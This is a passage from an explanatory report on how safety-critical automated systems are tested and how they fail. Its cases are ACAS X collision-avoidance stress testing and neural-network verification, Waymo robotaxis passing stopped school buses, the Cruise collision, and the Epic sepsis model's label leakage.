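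These counts come from a search for failures that started from dangerous positions, so they are not failure rates, and the other 82 two-aircraft encounters were not necessarily safe.

### ACAS X compared with TCAS

To find encounters that ACAS X handles worse than TCAS, Lee and colleagues ran two copies of the simulator with the same seeds, one using ACAS X and the other TCAS. They rewarded the search when aircraft nearly collided under ACAS X and penalised it when they nearly collided under TCAS. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each, 27,000 in total. Of these, 28 paths from 10 starting positions contained a near collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS. When they swapped the systems to look for failures of TCAS, they found 39 such paths from 22 starting positions.

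Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that the search found 39% more failures of TCAS, in line with earlier random simulations. This count is weak evidence about which system is safer, and the random simulations are much better evidence. Several paths can come from one starting position, and the count also depends on how easily the search finds each system's failures. Even if both systems were equally easy to break, a split as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

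The search is more useful for explaining the failures. ACAS X waits longer than TCAS before alerting, which helps it avoid unnecessary alerts. In simulations based on recorded data, it issued 52% fewer alerts. But in one encounter, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and the ACAS X advisory came too late. TCAS alerted both pilots earlier and prevented the near collision. In one TCAS failure, the system issued advisories and then reversed them. The pilots responded after a delay, when the aircraft had already crossed in altitude, so each response brought the aircraft back together, and they crossed three times.

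### From the likeliest path to a failure rate

The most likely failure path can account for very little of the total risk. Suppose one path has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and 10,000 other paths have a probability of 10⁻⁷ each, for a combined 10⁻³. Fixing only the most likely path would remove about 0.1% of the failures.

Lee and colleagues' values are also probability densities rather than probabilities, because turn and climb rates vary continuously. The two-aircraft encounter with the altitude crossing, for example, has a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. These densities can help rank paths within the model, but they depend on the units of measurement, and their sum is not a failure rate.

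Importance sampling can estimate a rate from simulations that make failures more common. The tester draws each run x from a distribution q that favours failures, instead of the original distribution p, and gives the run a weight of p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate is

(1/N) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that fail

The weights correct for the extra failures. Suppose a near collision happens only when both pilots dive at the same moment, and each does so independently with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The true rate is one in a million. If the tester makes each pilot dive half the time, a quarter of the runs fail, and each failure has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.25 = 4 × 10⁻⁶. In 300 runs there will be about 75 failures, which gives an estimate of

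75 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ / 300 = 10⁻⁶

The standard error is 10%, the same as for 100 million plain runs.

The method can badly underestimate the failure rate if q gives some failures too little probability. Suppose another type of near collision happens only when neither pilot dives, with a probability of 10⁻⁵. In the altered simulation, neither pilot dives in only a quarter of the runs, so 300 runs have less than a 0.1% chance of including this failure. The tester would almost certainly report a rate of one in a million when the true rate is eleven in a million, and the calculated error would not reflect the missed failures.

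Long encounters are also a problem because the weights multiply at each step. If p/q is 1.2 at each of 50 steps, the final weight is about 9,100, and one such run can dominate the estimate. Testers can keep every weight below 10 by drawing a tenth of the runs from the original distribution.

Adaptive stress testing does not by itself provide a failure rate, because it keeps changing how it chooses seeds and saves only the best paths. To estimate one, a tester could use the failures the search finds to design a fixed sampling distribution q, then draw new runs from q. Lee and colleagues cite earlier uses of importance sampling to find rare events but report no failure rate from their own search.

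### Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks

A proof can sometimes show that a small neural network has no failures, which a search can't do. ACAS Xu's table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an experimental replacement that uses 45 networks and less than 3 megabytes. Others have tried to shrink the tables without a learned model, as in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026).

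Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The system uses a separate network for each combination of the previous advisory and one of nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

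The networks have 300 hidden units each. A unit calculates a weighted sum z and outputs max(0, z), which is either z or zero. If a tester knows which case applies to every unit, the whole network is linear, and standard methods can check whether any input breaks a given property. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. The Reluplex program avoids most of them by working out which values each unit can take and trying both cases only when necessary, often for only about 10% of the units. If no combination allows an input that breaks the property, the program has proved the property. Otherwise it returns an input that breaks it.

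| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| For a distant, much slower aircraft, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| For an aircraft straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
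| For a slower aircraft straight ahead and moving away, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| Four properties require a particular advisory in a limited region, such as "strong right" for a nearby aircraft approaching from the left | 1 each | Proved |
| With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

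The researchers later judged the 35 failures acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the other aircraft is far away. The failure in the last row was a real disagreement with the original table. The researchers had already seen this disagreement in simulations and planned to correct it by retraining.

The proved properties cover small regions. The property about an approaching aircraft applies only at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. Reluplex also used ordinary computer arithmetic, so its results were not fully guaranteed against rounding errors. Verification has since become faster. The first property in the table took more than four days of computing, while *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025)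 lists many ACAS Xu problems that the fastest programs solved in under three seconds.

These properties concern individual advisories, so a network can be proved to satisfy many of them and still fail to keep aircraft apart. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examined whole encounters by working backwards from near collisions to check which earlier states and advisories could have led to them. Even assuming perfect sensors, pilots who obey immediately, and another aircraft that flies straight, it found encounters in which the networks failed to keep the aircraft apart.

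*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) also proved safety over whole encounters, but for two simpler, notional systems. Research models can differ greatly from real systems. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that one open-source version of ACAS Xu fixes the aircraft's own speed at 200 feet per second, whereas the full standard covers speeds from zero to about 1,013 feet per second.

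Proof methods can also bound the failure rate. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates a property. Those bounds depend on the assumed distribution of inputs, just as a failure rate from simulation depends on the assumed traffic.

### How far the simulator can be trusted

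The failures a search finds, and any failure rate importance sampling gives, hold only for the simulator's model of pilots, sensors and traffic. In the FAA figures, the same version of ACAS Xa had a near collision in 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters in one set and 187 of every 10,000 in another, a hundredfold difference that comes from the simulated conditions.

A simulator also can't produce failures from causes it leaves out. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) notes that, according to FAA guidance, tracking errors can cause false advisories, including when an aircraft briefly tracks itself as a threat. Lee and colleagues' search could not have found these failures because its simulated sensors were noiseless.

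The simulator is based on real flights mainly through its traffic model, which researchers built from a large collection of radar recordings. The model should therefore reproduce common manoeuvres fairly well. A stronger check would be to compare climb rates, closest approaches and alerts in simulated encounters with those in recordings set aside for the purpose. Lee and colleagues report no such check of their complete simulator. Even a good match on ordinary flights would be weak evidence that the simulator is accurate for the extreme combinations that the search selects, because few such combinations would appear in the recordings.

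Collisions are too rare to serve as a check. The world's jets fly about 75 million hours a year, so at the current rate there is one collision roughly every nine years. To detect a 20% reduction at two standard errors, observers would need about 180 collisions under the old system, which would take more than 1,500 years. Alerts are common enough to compare much sooner, so airlines could test the simulated reduction of 52%.

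There appears to be no public comparison of simulated and in-service results for ACAS X, and service experience is recent. The FAA's approval standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020, but *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation (Maggard, 2023), reported that no manufacturer had yet applied for certification. A trade article republished by the International Federation of Airworthiness says that European airspace opened to the system in March 2025 and that it is now replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft, but gives no accident or alert rate. In June 2026, the US Congress was still debating whether to require ACAS X (AIN, 2026).

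### Adaptive searches in 2026

Recent work on learned systems also uses earlier results to guide the next test, but often with a different search method. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes adaptive stress testing itself as a way to assess ship systems without seeing their internal workings, though such systems need not contain a learned model.

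In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) note that the failures an autonomous system shows in a simulator often don't occur in the real system. Their method runs many scenarios in the simulator and a few on the real system, then uses the differences to correct the simulator's predictions and choose the next real tests. This makes better use of a small number of real trials, but it still requires a real system on which failures are acceptable.

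For language models, *CART* (2026) starts from fixed test prompts and adapts them based on the model's answers. It found weaknesses that replaying the original prompts missed. The paper cautions that the share of tests devoted to a type of failure is not an estimate of how common that failure is in use.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) adds statistical control to this kind of search, so an auditor can keep choosing new tests without raising the risk of a false alarm above a set limit. In experiments, the researchers deliberately made an AI system worse on some questions, and adaptive audits found the weak areas much more often than audits with a fixed plan. The fixed audits often passed the system, and the researchers warn that people could mistake such a pass for evidence of robustness. When the system had no such weakness, the more adaptive audits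 needed substantially more observations to pass it.

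## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

ACAS X has little public record in service, but driverless taxis cover millions of miles a week on public roads. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs them in several American cities. The driving system uses cameras, radar and laser sensors to detect other road users, predicts what each will do next, and plans the car's path. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. At the time, the company was reporting that its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

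### Testing before release

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo decides that new software is ready. Engineers run the software in simulation, partly by replaying recorded drives and altering them. On closed courses, they stage situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for in traffic. Employees then sit behind the wheel on public roads, ready to take over, before any car drives without them.

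Much of this testing is scenario-based. The tester writes down a situation, the behaviour it requires, and a way of deciding whether the car passed. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo draws its emergency scenarios from human crash data, its own test driving and expert knowledge. Waymo runs the scenarios in simulation and compares the car with a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the danger.

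In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Blad reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) that the girl had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Waymo made a similar comparison, saying that its car had braked to under 6 mph before hitting her and that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph.

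The catalogue that Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe covers emergencies caused by other road users. At a stopped school bus, nobody else has done anything wrong, and there may be nothing to hit. Traffic law still requires the car to wait, but a car that drove past without hitting anything would pass a test that counts only collisions, so other tests have to check that it waits.

### From operating conditions to scenarios

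The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, defines it in a 2025 letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, as including limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic or road.

To derive scenarios, testers work out what a car will meet within the ODD and what the law requires there. An ODD that includes Austin's streets on weekday mornings includes school buses. In Texas, a driver approaching a school bus that is showing its stop signals must stop and remain stopped. The testers then list what can vary:

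- The car approaches from behind, from the front or from a side street.
- The road has one lane each way, has several, or meets another road at a junction.
- The bus shows amber lights, red lights, red lights with its stop arm out, or an arm that is folding away.
- It is day, dusk or night.
- The children are visible or hidden.
- The bus waits for 10 seconds, 30 seconds or two minutes.

These choices give 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 648 scenarios, few enough to simulate for every new release. For much longer lists, testers can use an automated search like the one Lee and colleagues ran on ACAS X. The pass condition matters as much as the list, because if each run ended as soon as the car stopped, software that stopped and then drove on too early would pass.

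### Proving safety by driving

A developer could also try to prove that a car is safe by driving it a long way. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated the distance. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the arithmetic behind the rule of three, the number of miles without a death needed to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse is

−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

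A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. If deaths occurred at the same rate as with human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take the fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

Waymo's fleet is much larger. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about 2 million a week. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take a little over two and a half years.

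But the calculation assumes that the system stays the same, and Waymo keeps updating its software. The release behind the school-bus failures ran on much of the fleet for about eight weeks, or roughly 16 million miles. Philip Koopman, who has worked on autonomous-vehicle safety for about 30 years, objects that most of Waymo's 100 million miles were on other versions of the software (*The Waymo School Bus Problem*). Even with no deaths in those eight weeks, the 95% upper bound from that release's miles alone would be about 19 deaths per 100 million miles, 17 times the human rate. To count earlier miles as evidence, Waymo needs good grounds for believing that the update made nothing worse.

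### What the cars did

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report, and thought other such incidents had very likely occurred.

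Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on 10 December. Waymo's software already had features to stop the cars from blocking "priority vehicles" such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way and moved the car on. The older features had not caused this behaviour before the release.

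Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software when Waymo filed the report. The company reported no collisions and linked 12 traffic citations to the fault.

The Austin Independent School District, which has cameras on its buses, counted more violations. Its 20 November letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), listed 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. One car had driven past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

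At least seven of the 19 violations were not among the 12 citations, and the recall report doesn't explain them. Koopman also points out that many of the cars in the videos never visibly stopped or slowed, which is hard to reconcile with a fault that makes a waiting car move off too soon. Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations from May 2025, before the faulty release, to January 2026 (Blad).

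The district demanded that Waymo stop driving in Austin from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*). On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during those hours and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on the recall eight days later.

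### Violations after the fix

Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and the cars involved may have had the old software. Later violations are stronger evidence, and the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

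At least one of the later cases involved a human mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes it. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus with flashing red lights and both stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

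A test of the driving software alone could not have caught the assistant's error. Testers would have to include the remote staff in the scenario, with the same images and time pressure they have at work. Waymo had also met the district in December to review the collection of data on buses' light patterns (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). This suggests that recognising the signals may also have been difficult, which the recall report's stated cause would not cover.

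On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. If schools were open for about 20 weeks of that period, the rule of three puts the citation rate below about 0.15 a week, a tenth of the rate of violations Austin had recorded a year earlier. That would be a real improvement, provided that the cars encountered as many school buses as before and that cameras and police would still have caught any violations.

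The NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, so its findings on the cause are due in early 2027.

### Whether Waymo had tested this

Waymo's 2017 safety report lists detecting and responding to school buses among the behaviours the company tests. The recall report mentions "successful validation" of the November fix but gives no details, and does not mention any school-bus tests of the August release.

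In its letter of 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for every test and simulation of this behaviour, with the criteria and findings, and for the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo's answers do not appear to be public. In NHTSA's separate investigation of the Santa Monica collision, the answer about tests is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The public therefore does not know whether Waymo tested the August release around stopped school buses or, if it did, what the results were.

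### Narrowing the operating conditions

Koopman argues that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain (ODD) once it knew its cars were mishandling them. Meeting the district's demand would have closed the Austin service for about eight hours every school day. Koopman suggests less drastic options, such as avoiding bus stops around their scheduled times, which school districts publish.

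Waymo has since narrowed its operating conditions in this way for other hazards. In 2026, it tightened its weather limits because its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, as NHTSA recorded in a recall notice. It also restricted freeway driving because the cars could enter closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA notice. Both restrictions were temporary while Waymo worked on the software.

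### A good average and a repeated failure

When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it also cited its overall record of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025)). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, reports a matching 92% reduction.

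They counted crashes of Waymo cars with nobody behind the wheel up to January 2025. For the human benchmark, they used police crash records and mileage estimates from the areas where Waymo operates, and adjusted for injury crashes that are not reported to the police. They also found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, though this estimate is less certain because such crashes are rarer.

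Differences this large are unlikely to come from the choice of benchmark alone. But the data end seven months before the August release, and the study leaves out violations that caused no crash. The benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Koopman sets a stricter standard, that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human in any specific situation.

The school-bus problem could hardly have shown up in the average anyway. Austin had 1.5 recorded violations a week while the whole fleet drove 2 million miles a week, which is one Austin violation per about 1.3 million fleet miles. Even if one violation in 100 had injured a child, that would have added one injury crash in about 130 million miles, more than twice the distance in the study.

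Waymo also claimed that its cars performed better than human drivers around school buses. It made this claim about the November software when it announced the recall, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), and repeated it in January. Its chief safety officer said that the cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week, and noted that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year (CBS News).

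Koopman reaches the opposite conclusion. He counts 24 violations by a fleet of about 200 cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, and estimates roughly 1 per 100 for human drivers. But he doesn't account for how much each car drives. NHTSA estimates that Waymo has 2,000 vehicles, which together drive 2 million miles a week. That is about 1,000 miles each, around four times as much as an average American car. Adjusting for mileage would reduce Waymo's violation rate from about twelve times the human rate to about three times. A fair comparison needs the violation rate per encounter with a stopped school bus, which neither side has published.

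### The Cruise collision

A developer can easily write down the duty to stop for a school bus before releasing a car, but the chain of events in a San Francisco collision on 2 October 2023 was much harder to list in advance. The robotaxi in the collision belonged to Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and published their reports in January 2024.

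A human-driven car hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, and then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and failed to detect that she was under the car, although her legs were visible on a side camera. The software was designed to pull over after a side impact, so the car moved off and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, before it stopped again.

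In its recall of 950 vehicles, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had covered about 5 million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was 5% to 39%, so the absence of one would have been weak evidence that the software could handle it.

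A tester would probably not have written down the whole sequence. The last part, though, needs only a general requirement that a car must not move after a collision until the system has established that nobody is underneath. A tester could check this with a dummy under a stationary car, without having thought of a second driver or a pedestrian thrown from another lane. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Koopman also draws a lesson from the start of the sequence, that a robotaxi should recognise and respond to an accident happening nearby. A stress test can check this too, by staging a collision in the next lane and requiring the robotaxi to slow down.

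Cruise's recall changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision like this one. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

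## Sepsis alerts and retinal screening in the clinic

It can be hard to tell when a medical alert has failed. If a program flags a hospital patient who turns out to have sepsis, most tests count the alert as a success, even if a doctor had ordered antibiotics an hour earlier. This made a sepsis model used in hundreds of American hospitals look better than it was. Google's eye-screening system in Thailand read good photographs accurately, but nurses in ordinary clinics often couldn't take photographs that it would accept.

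### The developer's AUC and the Michigan test

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal reaction to an infection. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*), and prompt treatment reduces deaths.

More than half of American hospitals and health systems use electronic record software from Epic Systems. The software includes the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it throughout the stay. The score is a weighted sum of vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and earlier illnesses. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely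 used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic's internal documents and other data it had reported gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* what they described as the first independent external validation of the Epic model, meaning a test on data from a place that had no part in developing the model. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%), and the model's AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

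By these counts, 843 of the 6,971 flagged patients had sepsis, or about one in eight. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives a ratio of one in 15, which doesn't match the counts. It also reports that staff who rechecked patients at every high score would have to make 109 checks to find one person who would develop sepsis within four hours.

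Many of the correct alerts would not have changed a patient's treatment. Only 183 of the 843 were for patients who did not get antibiotics in time, and staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one of them. Of the 1,709 patients the model missed, 60% got timely antibiotics anyway, according to Healthcare Innovation, and about 680 did not. The model therefore caught only about a fifth of the patients whom doctors were slow to treat.

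### Predicting what doctors already suspect

The timing of a prediction matters because doctors often act before a patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A typical case might go like this:

1. At 10:00, a patient has a fever and a fast pulse. The doctor suspects a serious infection and orders a blood culture.
2. At 10:20, the doctor orders antibiotics.
3. At 10:40, the model recalculates. Medicines are among its inputs, so the antibiotic order pushes the score over the alert threshold.
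4. At 11:15, the patient's results meet the definition of sepsis.
5. Months later, a tester takes the highest score from before 11:15 and records a correct prediction, 35 minutes early.

The sepsis alert came 20 minutes after the doctor had ordered treatment. By then, the model's inputs contained traces of the answer it was supposed to predict, a problem researchers call label leakage.

A model needs no medical insight to do well on such a test. Suppose it gives every patient a random score from 0 to 49 and adds 50 if anyone orders antibiotics. Suppose also that 60% of sepsis patients have an antibiotic order before they meet the definition, and 10% of other patients have one at some point. If a tester picks one patient from each group, there is a 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% chance that only the sepsis patient has the order, and a 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% chance that only the other patient does. In the remaining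 42% of pairs, the higher score is a matter of luck. The AUC is therefore

0.54 + 0.42/2 = 0.75

That is almost the bottom of Epic's reported range, for a model with no foresight at all.

Epic's choice of training labels made leakage more likely. Healthcare Innovation reports that the developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model was therefore trained to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis and its onset, which he considers imprecise and of little clinical use.

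*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), published two years before the Michigan study, tested the model on 8,206 stays at five hospitals in Colorado. One of the researchers worked for Epic. The model's AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score. But the model typically reached its alert threshold 7 hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test, which doctors use to check for sepsis. These hospitals did not run the model in their emergency departments, which may explain part of the delay.

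Kamran and colleagues measured the effect directly, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They scored the same model three times, each time with a different cut-off for which predictions counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
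| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as a sign of treatment. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about what random flagging would produce, since 4.9% of all patients had it.

The AUC of 0.47 probably overstates how much the Epic model depended on doctors. Kamran and colleagues represented each hospital stay by the highest score the model gave during it. A sepsis patient's record stopped at the first order, often within hours, while the record of someone who never needed treatment ran until discharge and had more chances to reach a high score. The AUC of a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. As a rough estimate, 0.09 of the Epic model's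 fall of 0.15 came from having less data and less time, and 0.06 came from its reliance on orders. Neither model was of much use before treatment began. The study covers one medical centre, and doctors sometimes order a lactate test or fluids for reasons other than sepsis.

Epic could have run this test before selling the model. Hospital records contain the time of each order, so a tester only has to discard the predictions made after the first order.

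### Epic's reply and its second model

Epic replied that the 2021 study had used a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had left out the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. Jercich quotes the company as arguing that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the system with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths.

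The argument about the threshold doesn't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. The 183 patients are a fairer point, although finding them would have meant checking nearly 7,000. The reduction in deaths at Prisma would matter more than any AUC if the model caused it, but other changes in care over the same period could have caused it instead.

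In 2022, Epic released a second version, which uses decision trees and lets each hospital adjust it to its own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues followed it at four health systems after it went live, covering 227,091 hospital and emergency visits, 7,401 of them with sepsis. The AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, while Epic's own figures were 0.83 to 0.86. The original version, running silently on the same patients, got 0.65 to 0.84.

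The new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. This is good evidence that Epic fixed much of the problem, but the figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.47, because the two studies defined sepsis differently. The new study also included many emergency patients who went home within hours, and they are probably easy to tell apart from sepsis patients.

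False alarms remain common. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. Each health system can find its own threshold by first running the model without showing staff the alerts.

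The ratio of false to true alarms also depends on what testers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies evaluate each patient once, usually by the highest prediction. A nurse deciding whether to act on a high score needs to know how often such a score precedes sepsis. When Wong and colleagues judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours, only 2% to 4% of the high scores were correct.

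Two features of the study make the new model look better than it may be. At Michigan, the analysis excluded 30% of sepsis cases because the patients had no blood count in the first hour, which the model needs to give a reliable score that early. Counting those cases as misses would reduce the share caught from 60% to about 42%. The definition of sepsis also required clinicians to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an untreated case could not count as a miss, and an alert that prompted those orders could help make its own prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that the alerts had only a small effect on which patients met the definition.

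Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version as of August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### How often accuracy falls on outside data

Many medical models perform worse on outside data than on their developers' test data. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 86 algorithms that had both an internal and an external test. Performance was lower on the external data for 70 of them (81%), and for 21 (24%) it fell by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, usually the AUC. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* cites a review with nearly the same figures, but describes the larger falls as more than 10% rather than at least 0.10.

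If changing hospitals made no difference, about 43 of the 86 would have done worse by chance, so chance alone can't explain why 70 did. Some of the drops in performance may still have little to do with the new hospital, because developers tend to publish the version that did best on their own test data, and it may have done best partly by luck.

A second review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found an average fall of 6% in 77 direct comparisons. Results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% fall, and 17 of the 77 studies (22%) reported a fall of more than 10%. The two reviews therefore roughly agree on how common large falls are.

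A developer who knows only the internal result should expect a small drop in performance at a new hospital and allow for a large one. Kumar, Dougherty and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care*, describe a program for detecting neck fractures that caught about 90% of them in one large study and 55% in a later evaluation in real use. One good external validation doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere, because hospitals differ. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the original Epic model did worse where sepsis was more common.

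### Google's retinal screening in Thailand

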